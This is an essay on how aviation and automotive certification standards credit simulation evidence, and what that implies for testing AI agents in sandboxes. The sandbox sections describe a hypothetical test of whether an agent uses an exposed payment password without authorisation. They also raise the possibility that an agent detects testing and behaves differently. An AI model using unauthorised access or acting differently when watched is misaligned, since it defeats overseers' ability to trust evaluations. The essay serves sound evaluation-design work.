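# How Much Credit Assurance Standards Give Simulation Evidence, and What That Implies for Testing AI Agents

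## What it means for a simulation to earn credit

Certification is the process by which a public authority, or an assessor working for it, accepts that an aircraft or car is safe enough to use. Applicants support their case with design documents, physical tests and, increasingly, computer simulations, which can cover situations too rare or dangerous to stage on a track or in the air. Authorities accept simulation results only for stated purposes, and they want evidence about the simulator as well as the vehicle. Developers of AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks) rely on similar evidence when they test an agent in an isolated computer environment and cite the results as a reason to think it is safe.

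Suppose a driverless car's software has passed a million simulated pedestrian crossings. In each run, a simulated person stepped into the road, the software received simulated camera and radar data, and a checking program recorded that the car stopped in time.

Strictly, simulation runs support conclusions only about simulated crossings. Suppose the runs are independent draws from a fixed population of simulated crossings, and the software fails on a fraction p of that population. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, so a million runs without a failure put the simulated failure rate below about three in a million, with 95 percent confidence. Real crossings differ from those the simulator's designers wrote, so the failure rate on the street equals the simulated rate plus whatever discrepancy the simulator introduces. Another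 million runs would reduce the statistical uncertainty about the simulated rate but would not change the discrepancy.

So the assessor has to ask about things the score doesn't show. Did the million runs cover a million different situations, or a dozen with small changes in walking speed? Did they include a child behind a parked van, or rain at dusk? Did the car pass as long as it touched nobody? Was the simulator running the same software version as the car? Has anyone driven the real car towards a dummy on a test track and compared its braking with the simulated braking?

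The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, allows testing in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads, but does not allow testing to rely on simulation alone. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, so far as they fall within the vehicle's operational design domain (the conditions in which the system's makers intend it to operate). In one test, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h, including with objects such as a ball or a shopping bag present. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated parking and did not change these provisions.

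A few track runs cannot cover every speed, road surface and lighting condition in the domain. The manufacturer must still satisfy the authority that the vehicle stays under safe control in untested conditions. The million simulated crossings could help with this if the simulator is credible.

### The vocabulary

A piece of evidence earns certification credit when an authority or assessor accepts that it satisfies a requirement, wholly or in part. Simulated driving runs, for example, earn credit if the authority accepts them in place of physical tests it would otherwise demand. Credit applies only to a specific requirement, so a million simulated runs might earn it for the claim that a car yields at marked crossings in daylight but not for the claim that it detects people at night.

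Such claims are usually part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The top claim might be that a driverless shuttle poses no unreasonable risk on its route, which in the EU regulation means no more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. A narrower claim, that the shuttle yields to pedestrians, supports the top claim, and the simulation results support the narrower one. The safety case also needs a reason to expect that a shuttle that yields to simulated pedestrians will yield to real ones, and much of the work after a simulation campaign goes into supplying that reason.

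Two separate checks on the simulator contribute to it. Verification of a simulator means checking that it correctly implements the model its makers intended. Validation means checking, against real-world data, that it is accurate enough for its intended use. If the designers decided that a wet road halves the grip of the tyres, verification establishes that the program does halve it, and validation establishes, from measured braking distances, whether halving was right. A simulator can pass verification perfectly and still describe a road that does not exist. (Engineers also speak of verifying and validating the car or the flight software itself, which is a different job with the same name.)

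The checking program also needs scrutiny, because nobody will watch a million recordings and a bug that marks near misses as passes could go unnoticed. Tool qualification means showing that a software tool can be trusted for a job whose results will not be fully checked by other means. In avionics, a tool must be qualified when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output, according to *DO-330 Introduction*, a guide from the consultancy AFuzion.

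Credibility is justified confidence in a simulation's results for one stated purpose. *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (Padfield, van't Hoff and colleagues, 2023) defines it more loosely, as the quality of being "convincing or believable". Good graphics might be enough to meet that definition, but the paper's procedure for helicopters also requires comparison with flight-test data and an analysis of the remaining uncertainty. The paper adds that one model can have different fidelities depending on its use. The European Commission breaks credibility into five properties: what the simulation can do and at what risk, how well it reproduces the target data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and how well it suits the driving conditions and the assessment at hand. The assessment sets an "envelope" within which the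 manufacturer may use the tool. For example, a simulator that has proved accurate on braking distances may have no credibility for testing whether a camera detects a dark coat at dusk.

### What is real in a simulation

People use the word "simulation" for at least three arrangements, and they differ in which part of the test is real.

In model-based avionics development, engineers express a piece of flight logic, such as the rule that limits how steeply an autopilot may bank the aircraft, as an executable model, often a block diagram. They then simulate it by feeding it test inputs on an ordinary computer. This doesn't test the code that engineers later derive from the model, so the model can behave perfectly even if that code contains an error or misbehaves on the target computer, the hardware that will run it in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *Airborne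 Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) therefore says that applicants should justify in detail each review or analysis objective that they propose to meet by simulating a model.

Driving simulation usually puts the real software in an artificial world, though how much of the test is real varies. In the European Commission's terms, software-in-the-loop testing can run a complete implementation "very close to the final one" on a general-purpose computer. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the final software on the final hardware of a vehicle subsystem, with its inputs and outputs connected to a simulation. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing connects a real vehicle to a virtual environment. Tests also differ in whether the world responds to the car. Replaying a recorded street to the software is open-loop testing, because the recorded pedestrian keeps walking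 even if the car brakes. In closed-loop testing, the simulated pedestrian responds to what the car does. In both cases, the main doubt is about the world around the software, including the sensor data the software receives.

Flight simulation replaces the whole physical system, including the aerodynamics, rotor, engine and controls, with mathematical models. Often only the pilot is real, sitting in a mock cockpit. Padfield and colleagues therefore ask two questions about fidelity: whether the computed aircraft moves as the real one would, and whether the cues that reach the pilot (the view, the motion, the feel of the controls) are good enough to make the pilot react as in flight. Engineers answer the first with measurements from an instrumented aircraft. Simulation of this kind can replace much physical testing. EUROCAE's *ED-342 "Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification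 of VTOL"*, published in September 2026 for aircraft that take off and land vertically, covers piloted simulations that partly or fully replace flight tests of how the aircraft handles. Padfield and colleagues are more cautious about helicopters. They say much remains to be done before simulation alone could earn full credit across all the flight requirements.

### A sandboxed evaluation from start to finish

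A sandboxed agent evaluation tests an AI agent on tasks in an isolated computer environment that stands in for the real one. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent that looks after a company's servers will use access that nobody authorised it to use. The evaluators ask the agent to find out why the nightly backup of a customer database has stopped working and to repair it. They also leave a password for the company's payment service in a configuration file. The agent does not need this password for the repair.

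Next they build the agent's surroundings. A container, in effect a sealed-off computer inside a larger one, holds the database, the broken backup script and several months of invented logs. The payment service is a mock tool, a program that accepts requests in a real payment service's format and returns plausible replies but moves no money. The agent can also write to a colleague, whose answers come from a script or another AI model.

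The harness is the software that builds the sandbox, connects the model to its tools, runs the task and records what happens. It starts a fresh container and sends the model its instructions and a list of available tools. When the model requests an action, the harness executes it in the container and returns the output. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a step limit. The transcript is the full record of instructions, actions and outputs, plus any reasoning the harness can capture.

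The grader is the program, AI model or person that decides whether a run passes or fails. Here, a program can search the mock payment service's log and fail any run in which a request used the password. It is harder for a program to judge whether the agent warned its colleague about the exposed password, so the evaluators might give the transcript to a second AI model with written marking instructions and read a sample themselves. Because a model's behaviour varies between runs, the harness repeats the task, say 300 times. If no request in any run uses the password, the score is zero failures in 300. On the same assumptions as in the pedestrian case, that puts the failure rate for this task in this sandbox below about 1 percent.

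Of the three arrangements, driving simulation is the most like the agent sandbox. The model under test is the real one, with the same learned parameters that customers will use, but the company, the colleague and the consequences are artificial. The loop is closed because the mock service and the imitation colleague respond to what the agent does. In one respect, the sandbox is easier to make realistic than a driving simulator. A camera image of a street is difficult to fake, whereas the container's command line is real, and its text reaches the model in the same form as it would in deployment.

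The word "real" needs some care because a deployed agent consists of a model plus its standing instructions, its tools and the developer's filters and monitors, and a test harness may reproduce these only roughly. A sandbox result for the bare model is then closer to a software-in-the-loop test than to a test of the finished car. The assessor's questions about the million crossings also apply here: how varied the tasks were, what counted as a pass, and whether anyone has compared behaviour in the sandbox with behaviour at work. A further question, with no ready counterpart for an ordinary braking system, is whether the agent can tell that it is being tested and acts differently because of it.

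### The standards and their legal force

Four standards supply most of the rules against which these questions can be set.

DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, covers the planning, development and checking of aircraft software. The US standards body RTCA issued it in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent ED-12C. The FAA accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show compliance with the airworthiness rules. An applicant who uses it must follow the FAA's guidance in all applicable respects. The harmonised European text is *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, issued by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency.

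ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers functional safety in road vehicles, meaning hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic equipment, such as a camera that stops working. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow in the image from a working camera. Both standards are voluntary, but they matter in EU approvals because the European Commission requires assessors of a driving system's safety concept to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, the earlier version of ISO 21448.

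UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for building and evaluating a safety case for products that move and operate without human supervision, above all self-driving cars. The US standards organisation UL Standards & Engagement issued the third edition in 2023. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. UL sets out the topics that the safety case must address but leaves pass/fail criteria and acceptable levels of risk to others.

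The safety case is now part of international vehicle regulation. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). In the session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case, audited safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. These rules, like the four standards, apply to vehicles and other machines that move, so none of them covers an AI agent repairing a database.

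## Avionics software: what DO-178C accepts from simulation

An applicant who uses DO-178C starts with a software level, which depends on the worst effect the software could have if it misbehaved. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft's systems, not the software team, determines that effect. Level A is for software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, Level B a hazardous one, Level C a major one, and Level D a minor one. Level E software has no effect on safety, and DO-178C sets no objectives for it.

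An objective is a statement the applicant must show to be true, such as "High-level requirements comply with system requirements". DO-178C suggests activities for meeting each objective, but applicants may propose others if the authority agrees. Applicants record the evidence in named documents, including the Software Verification Results. The FAA expects them to satisfy every objective for their software's level and produce all the associated documents.

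Most of the technical objectives concern the chain from requirements to machine code. Suppose a system requirement forbids an airliner's autopilot from banking the aircraft more than 30 degrees. The software team turns this into high-level requirements to hold the output at 30 degrees when the navigation software commands more, and to disconnect the autopilot if the bank sensor fails. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write source code from them. A compiler turns the source code into executable object code, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs.

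*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, sets out what each level adds. Level D deals mainly with the high-level requirements and the executable code. The high-level requirements must be accurate and consistent, and must comply with the system requirements and trace back to them. The executable code must comply with the high-level requirements, handle abnormal inputs and be compatible with the target computer. Level C adds checks on the low-level requirements and the source code, and the tests must execute every statement in the code. At Level B, the tests must also exercise every outcome of each decision in the code, and for many objectives someone other than the developer must do the checking. Level A requires independent checking for more objectives and adds a stricter measure of test coverage.

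The stricter measure is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the bank limiter outputs 30 degrees only if the autopilot is engaged, the sensor is valid and the command exceeds 30 degrees. These three conditions have eight true-or-false combinations, but four tests are enough. One test has all three conditions true, and each of the others makes a different condition false while keeping the other two true. In general, n independent conditions need at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

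Developers of AI agents could fairly easily adopt DO-178C's levels, requiring more evidence for an agent that can move money than for one that only reads logs. The chain from requirements to code is harder to copy, because nobody writes low-level requirements for a model's learned parameters. Structural coverage doesn't help much either, since one ordinary prompt can exercise most of the code that runs a language model. In avionics, simulation results are used alongside reviews, traces, coverage measurements and hardware tests, but developers who test an agent in a sandbox often lack most of this other evidence.

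### Why some tests have to run on the target

Under DO-178B, DO-178C's predecessor, tests could run on the target computer, on an emulator of it, or on a simulator on an ordinary host computer. An emulator reproduces the target's processor closely enough to run the same machine code. A host simulator may imitate the target less closely, and engineers often recompile the software to run on it.

In a 2011 draft memorandum on DO-178B projects, EASA set conditions for using such stand-ins. The applicant should describe the test environment, list how it differs from the hardware and software that will fly, and analyse each difference. The applicant should then justify, for every objective the tests are meant to support, why the differences do not prevent the software from meeting it. This justification should cover the entire executable code, not just individual components. If the test environment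 later changes, the applicant should repeat the affected tests or document why that is unnecessary. An applicant who wants credit for using a simulator or emulator should name the objectives concerned, and may also have to qualify the simulator as a tool.

EASA dropped this passage from its 2013 proposal for DO-178C projects and relied on coordination with FAA policies instead. The reason for the conditions remains that some errors only show up on the real computer. NASA's software handbook lists timing, memory use and hardware interrupts as typical examples. Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools, says testing on a desktop computer can exercise the software's functions but cannot demonstrate its non-functional properties, such as how long it takes to run.

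The bank limiter could go wrong in all of these ways, and none of the faults would be visible in its logic. If the flight computer must produce a new command every 20 milliseconds, a calculation that takes 2 milliseconds on a fast desktop might take 25 on the target and miss the deadline. The target may have too little memory for a chain of function calls that a desktop handles easily. A compiler for the flight processor may round numbers differently from a desktop compiler, or contain a bug. An interrupt from the bank sensor could arrive while the limiter is halfway through reading the previous value, causing the limiter to combine half of an old measurement with half of a new one.

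An agent's sandbox can hide similar faults. A mock payment service replies at once, but a real one may move the money and then time out before it confirms, so an agent that sensibly retries after an error will pay twice. Evaluators could write the document that EASA described. It would list each difference between the sandbox and the deployed system, including response times, and argue for each claim that the difference does not matter. If they have no such argument for a claim, the assessor has a reason to withhold credit for it.

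### What simulating a model can establish

DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, applies when engineers express requirements or designs as models. Because RTCA and EUROCAE sell the document, much of what follows about its clauses comes from regulators, user groups and vendors who describe or quote them.

The supplement distinguishes specification models, which replace high-level requirements, from design models, which replace low-level ones. EASA's 2011 draft had classified models by content, so that a model with any design detail counted as a design. EASA also wanted a separate set of requirements above the model, written in a different form, because without them engineers could only compare the model with itself.

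EUROCAE's *Model-based development and verification supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012) gives no guidance for models that engineers develop or use only for verification. The supplement covers a block diagram of the bank limiter, because the flight code comes from the diagram, but not a mathematical model of the aircraft built only to see how the limiter performs in simulated flight. An agent's sandbox, with its mock payment service and scripted colleague, is also a model built only for testing. The supplement's rules can therefore show how carefully to define a simulation claim, but not how to establish that the simulated surroundings are accurate.

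Section MB.6.8.1 governs the use of simulation in place of reviews and analyses, which people otherwise do by reading and reasoning. Simulation may address four objectives for high-level requirements: compliance with the system requirements, accuracy and consistency, verifiability, and accuracy of algorithms. The same four apply to low-level requirements, except that these must comply with the high-level requirements. Simulation may also address three objectives for the software architecture: compatibility with the high-level requirements, consistency, and verifiability. *Qualified Model Verification*, from MathWorks, the maker of the modelling tool Simulink, gives a condensed version of the same list for design models.

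The list does not include compatibility with the target computer, conformity to the project's standards, traceability, or the integrity of the partitions that keep one program from interfering with another. Running a model cannot establish these. For example, a simulated limiter can hold 30 degrees perfectly even if some of its blocks don't trace to a requirement.

An applicant who uses simulation takes on three further objectives for each set of requirements. The simulation cases, the procedures for running them and the results must all be correct, with any discrepancy in the results explained. FTP1002 (2018), a topic paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, explains that these objectives are in addition to the original ones. The paper is informational and not official policy. It addresses the concern that the tables could be misread to mean that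 applicants who had reviewed the simulation's cases, procedures and results no longer had to show that the requirements complied with the system requirements. According to the paper, those reviews must themselves make sure the simulation fulfils the original objective.

Evaluators can easily make the same mistake with agents. Suppose they check that all 300 runs of the backup task started from a clean container, that the grader read the right log and that nobody miscounted. These checks show that the test ran properly, but they don't show whether the task gave the agent any real temptation to use the password, which the claim depends on.

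### How the FAA tightened and then reworded the rule

The FAA and EASA both thought the supplement needed clarification. EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013), a proposed memorandum, stated that DO-178C and its supplements gave too little guidance on using model simulation for credit. It adopted a criterion from the FAA's *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013). Applicants who combined simulation with reviews and analyses had to show that the combination would detect every error that reviews and analyses alone could detect. Those who combined simulation with testing had to show that the combination would detect every error that testing on the target alone could detect. The FAA added that applicants could also take this approach outside model-based projects.

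The new method must catch every error that the old one would have caught. This definition of adequate substitution is hard to improve on, but showing that a method meets it is very difficult because nobody can list every error a careful reviewer might find. An applicant could plant known errors in a model and compare how many each method catches, but the results would be evidence about the planted errors only.

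The FAA's 2017 circular, AC 20-115D, replaced the 2013 one and dropped the comparison. Under paragraph 8.a(3), the applicant identifies which review and analysis objectives simulation will satisfy, alone or in combination with reviews and analyses, and justifies in detail how the simulation "fully satisfies" each one. Reviews and analyses must satisfy the rest. EASA's matching text has the same clause.

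Under this wording, the applicant has to make an argument for each objective but no longer has to prove a general equivalence. The wording also rules out the familiar shortcut of citing one large simulation campaign in support of everything. A developer who applied the rule to the backup agent would have to say which claim the 300 runs support. They might support the claim that the agent does not use this exposed password while repairing a backup. The claim that the agent respects access limits in general would need its own justification, which one task in one sandbox could not provide.

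### Simulation and the executable code

Section MB.6.8.2 covers the code that runs in flight, for which simulation gets less credit. According to TASKING's *DO-331/ED-216 Model-Based Development and Verification Supplement* (2026), a vendor's guide that quotes the clause, engineers verify executable code primarily by testing, but a combination of model simulation and specific analysis can partially satisfy some of the testing objectives. The main one is that the code complies with the high-level requirements. Others concern how much of the code's structure the tests cover and how its components exchange data and control. Engineers must complete each of these objectives with further work on the target hardware.

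Simulation earns this partial credit only if the simulated design model is the same one the code comes from. If engineers simulate version 7 of the limiter and generate code from version 8, the simulation is evidence about a different program from the one that will fly. The plans must also state in advance which requirements and tests the applicant will cover in the model and which on the target.

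Simulation cannot satisfy the objectives that the code complies with the low-level requirements, that it is robust, or that tests cover the low-level requirements, because simulation cases come from the requirements above the model. In a project with a design model, the model itself is the low-level requirement, so someone has to run the compiled code to find out whether it complies. TASKING's summary lists compliance with low-level requirements both among the objectives simulation can satisfy and among those it cannot, but the supplement's reason fits only the second list.

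Model coverage measures which parts of the model the simulation cases exercised, and structural coverage measures which parts of the code the tests exercised. A single block in a diagram can become a dozen lines of code with several branches, so full coverage of one does not imply full coverage of the other. According to TASKING, the supplement allows model coverage to count towards structural coverage only case by case, with the authority's agreement. Most organisations do some verification in the model and then confirm the results on the target.

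So simulation can reduce testing on the target but cannot replace it entirely. In comments that EASA published on an earlier draft of its guidance, the British defence company QinetiQ objected that two clauses seemed to contradict each other. One ruled out using simulation to show compatibility with the target, and the next let applicants analyse the differences between the simulation and the target and explain why they were acceptable. The clauses are consistent if the analysis supports only functional results. An applicant may argue that a desktop computer's faster clock doesn't affect whether the limiter stops at 30 degrees, but that argument doesn't show that the limiter finishes within 20 milliseconds on the target.

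### The bank limiter, objective by objective

Suppose the team draws the limiter as a design model in Simulink. One block cuts off commands beyond 30 degrees to either side, another limits how fast the command can change, and a switch disconnects the autopilot if the sensor reports a fault. The team writes simulation cases from the high-level requirements. One case raises the command slowly from 0 to 45 degrees and expects the output to stop at 30. Others approach the limit from the left, jump past it, hold the command exactly at it, or make the sensor fail mid-turn. Each case has an expected result, written down before the run, and a procedure that a colleague can repeat.

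| Objective | What it means for the limiter | Can simulation close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model complies with high-level requirements | The output stops at 30 degrees on both sides | Yes |
| Model is accurate and consistent | All blocks treat a left bank as negative | Yes |
| Model is verifiable | A test can tell a correct output from a wrong one | Yes |
| Algorithms are accurate | The output does not jump as the command crosses the limit | Yes |
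| Architecture is compatible with high-level requirements, consistent and verifiable | The blocks pass values to one another in the right order | Yes |
| Model is compatible with the target | The design suits the flight computer's speed and memory | No |
| Model conforms to standards and traces to requirements | Every block follows the modelling rules and has a reason to exist | No |
| Partitions hold | No other program can overwrite the limiter's data | No |
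| Code complies with high-level requirements | The compiled limiter stops at 30 degrees | In part |
| Tests cover the code's structure | Tests drive every decision in the code both ways | In part |
| Code complies with the model and is robust | The compiled limiter matches the diagram and survives nonsensical inputs | No |
| Code is compatible with the target | The limiter finishes within 20 milliseconds on the real hardware | No |

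Every "yes" applies only if the applicant has named the objective, justified using simulation for it, and shown that the cases, procedures and results are correct. If the limiter is Level A or B software, someone other than its designer must also check several of these points, including compliance and accuracy.

The simulation cases remain useful after the model is finished. MathWorks' *Qualified Software Testing* describes exporting test cases that one tool generated from a model and running them on the executable code on a target board, while another tool measures code coverage. The team can then compare the board's output with the model's for each case. A disagreement would suggest a fault in the code generator, the compiler or the hardware, which the simulation alone does not test.

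### The argument that DO-178C leaves unstated

DO-178C lists objectives but does not set out an argument that meeting them makes software safe. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct that argument as an assurance case, a safety case broadened to cover properties other than safety. They kept to the standard's words where they could, speculated as little as possible, and finished the reconstruction before they judged it. FAA specialists and others reviewed drafts, but the result does not represent FAA policy.

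At Level D, the main conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This depends on the high-level requirements being a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements, and on the executable code satisfying the high-level requirements. A second argument, about confidence in the first, uses the objectives on planning, checking the tests themselves, controlling versions, quality assurance and dealing with the certification authority. At Level C, Holloway and Graydon placed the low-level requirements in the confidence argument as well. Everything that Level A adds to Level B also belongs in the confidence argument, so the strictest level gives more reason to believe the same conclusion.

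In the reconstruction, an applicant can show that high-level requirements are accurate and consistent either by the traditional means or by simulation. Using simulation requires the three extra premises about cases, procedures and results, but the conclusion is the same.

The argument moves from two premises about correctness to a conclusion about safety. Holloway and Graydon find that step justified only because a separate safety process supplies the system requirements and checks whether any requirements the software team adds create new hazards. If the requirements cover everything necessary for safety, software that meets them is safe enough. If the system requirement had mistakenly specified 60 degrees instead of 30, the limiter could pass every row of the table and still be dangerous.

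The comparison with AI agents is weakest at the step from correctness to safety. A developer can require that an agent never use a password without authorisation, and can test whether it complies. But nobody has a complete list of requirements that would make an agent safe in an open-ended job, so even a perfect score against the written requirements would not show that the agent is safe.

Holloway and Graydon also had trouble finding the reasons behind the objectives. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why three objectives are enough for high-level requirements at Level D, so the reconstruction could only state that they are. The committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less about why, and less still about which level each objective belonged to. The committee had meant to write a rationale early to help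 settle its debates, but according to Pothon's *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012), the text came too late for that and went into the supporting document.

If the written reasons are thin, the case for DO-178C rests heavily on its service record, which is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Nobody can tell from a good record which objectives improved safety, or how much backup systems, cautious design and trained pilots contributed. A controlled comparison would need matched fleets, one of them flying with software developed without meeting one of the objectives, and no authority would approve that.

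The committee replied by appealing to experience. According to Pothon, it argued that industry and authorities had used DO-178B since 1992, that the standard's basic principles had shown their value, and that it struck an appropriate balance between effort and confidence. The committee therefore set out to update it "without raising the bar". That experience is a reasonable defence of the standard as a whole for the kind of software it has been used on, but it is a poor defence of any single objective and gives little support to a new use of the rules.

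DO-178C gives careful guidance on arguments from experience. The section list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) has separate headings for whether a product's service history is relevant, whether there is enough of it, and how the applicant collected and analysed problems. Relevance and sufficiency would be hard to show for an AI agent. Its developer may replace the model within months and change its tools even more often, so much of the history would belong to a different system. A sandbox procedure modelled on DO-178C would share the standard's discipline in naming claims and checking tests, but would lack the decades of flying that persuade people the discipline works.

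## Automated driving: how ISO 21448 and UL 4600 use simulation

DO-178C suits a bank limiter because engineers can write down nearly everything the limiter has to do. They can't do this for software that detects pedestrians, because no specification can list every way a person might appear to a camera. A car can therefore meet all its written requirements and still hit someone. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 address this problem, and both allow more use of simulation than DO-178C does.

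ISO (2022) defines the safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency may be in the specification, for example if it omits an uncommon road sign, or in the technology, if a sensor's range is too short. It does no harm until something in the traffic, called a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes.

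ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers every level of automation, from driver assistance to cars that need no driver. It includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep instead of supervising the car, but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. Anyone who applied it to AI agents would therefore need separate rules for hostile text planted in a web page or log file. The 2022 edition is still current, though ISO lists it as due for revision.

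ISO charges for access to the standard, so the description of its clauses below comes mainly from papers that paraphrase them and from *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the ISO document that the 2022 edition replaced.

### Four classes of scenario

A scenario is a short sequence of events in traffic, such as a car approaching a crossing as a child steps out. ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them.

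The developers of a radar-based emergency braking system, for example, know that it stops correctly behind a stationary lorry, so that scenario is known and not hazardous. They also know that a manhole cover can return an echo that looks like an obstacle, so driving over one is a known hazardous scenario. Other objects may cause radar errors that nobody has noticed, and those scenarios are unknown and hazardous. The remaining class, unknown scenarios that the system would handle well, needs no work.

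Developers try to make known hazardous scenarios safe by changing the design or restricting where the system operates, and they search for unknown hazardous ones. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) notes that the size of each area in the standard's diagram represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. One common hazardous scenario can injure more people than many rare ones.

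In the braking example in ISO's 2019 text, the developers first limit how hard and how long the system may brake, so that a false alarm is less likely to cause a serious rear-end collision. They then test the known triggers on a track, in simulation or on long drives. The system handles all of them except a drinks can moving in front of the car, which the developers accept because they assume moving cans are very rare. Only observation of real roads can test that assumption, because a simulator can show what the car does when it meets a can but not how often it will meet one.

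Evaluators who leave a password in a configuration file are likewise testing an AI agent in a scenario they already know about. They cannot infer from a perfect score how many hazardous scenarios they have not thought of.

### What clauses 9 to 12 ask of a simulation

Before testing, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk that counts as reasonable. For instance, the developer might use traffic statistics to set a limit of one accident per a given number of kilometres. The developer then translates the criterion into a validation target that a test can check, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given length. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers can split an overall criterion into targets for separate classes of scenario, to be met in simulation, on a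 track or on the road.

Clause 9 covers the plan for reaching these targets. The plan must cover the relevant scenarios sufficiently, and the developer must justify the effort put into each method. Simulation is one of the methods, and a developer who uses it must explain why it suits the target.

Clause 10 deals with known scenarios, where simulation is most straightforward. Khan and Vijay, in *Validation of Safety of the Intended Functionality for Autonomous Driving Systems*, give an example based on the 2019 text. A speed-assistance system reads road signs through a camera. A car travelling at 100 km/h, with another close behind, passes a billboard that displays the number of lives saved. The system mistakes this number for a speed limit, and if it slows the car suddenly, the car behind may hit it. Khan and Vijay propose comparing the reading with the speed limit on a digital map and alerting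 the driver if the two disagree. They build the scene in a simulator, run the modified system through it, and create variants by changing the speeds, the number of lanes, the weather and the time of day.

Simulation helps here because the simulator records exactly where every object is, while testers on a real road have only an incomplete picture from sensors. But the simulated sensor must fail the way the real one does. ISO's 2019 text allows developers to inject sensor errors into a simulation if they give a reason to believe that the error model represents the real phenomenon. If Khan and Vijay's simulated camera always read billboards correctly, the test would pass without checking how the system handles a misread billboard.

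Under clause 10, the developer must also show that the known hazardous scenarios are rare enough to meet the validation targets. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that this requires knowing how often those scenarios occur in traffic.

Clause 11 requires the developer to show, with sufficient confidence, that the risk from unknown scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safety measures. The 2019 version listed 12, including simulation of selected scenarios, randomised inputs, long-term vehicle tests and fleet tests. For each method, it calls for a justified test length and for inputs that represent either real operation in general or the specific use under test.

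A simulator can search for unknown scenarios by varying speeds, distances, weather and lighting, systematically or at random. This can expose combinations that no engineer would have tried, but every object in them must already be in the simulator. If the simulator has no model of a person in a wheelchair, no number of random runs will produce one, and the developer has to discover that case through real-world driving.

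Under Clause 12 of ISO 21448, reviewers use the combined results to recommend whether to release the system. In the 2019 version, they ask whether the tests covered every specified use, whether the testers exercised the function enough, and whether they saw any behaviour that could lead to harm. They can recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. The 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring after release, because drivers may encounter hazards that the tests missed, or traffic may change.

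*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises the standard's initial risk evaluation for ignoring exposure, which is how often a car meets the situation in which a hazard could do harm. The paper argues that this could be a step backwards from ISO 26262. It also points out that if the acceptance criterion is a number, such as a maximum probability of harm per hour, someone has to estimate every quantity that contributes to it. For rare events, that takes an enormous amount of driving.

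### How many miles without a failure

If n independent trials, such as the million simulated crossings, produce no failures, the failure rate p is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, p is about 3/n.

Driving isn't divided into separate trials, but the result is almost the same. If harmful events occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−rm), which is about 5 percent when m = 3/r. So to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below r, a developer has to drive about 3/r miles without a harmful event.

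Annex C of ISO 21448 gives this rule in a form that lets the developer choose the confidence level c:

m = −ln(1 − c) / r

The distance is 1/r at 63 percent confidence, three times as long at 95 percent, and 4.6 times as long at 99 percent. The standard does not prescribe a confidence level, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Two developers with the same acceptance criterion could therefore both follow the annex while one drives more than four times as far as the other.

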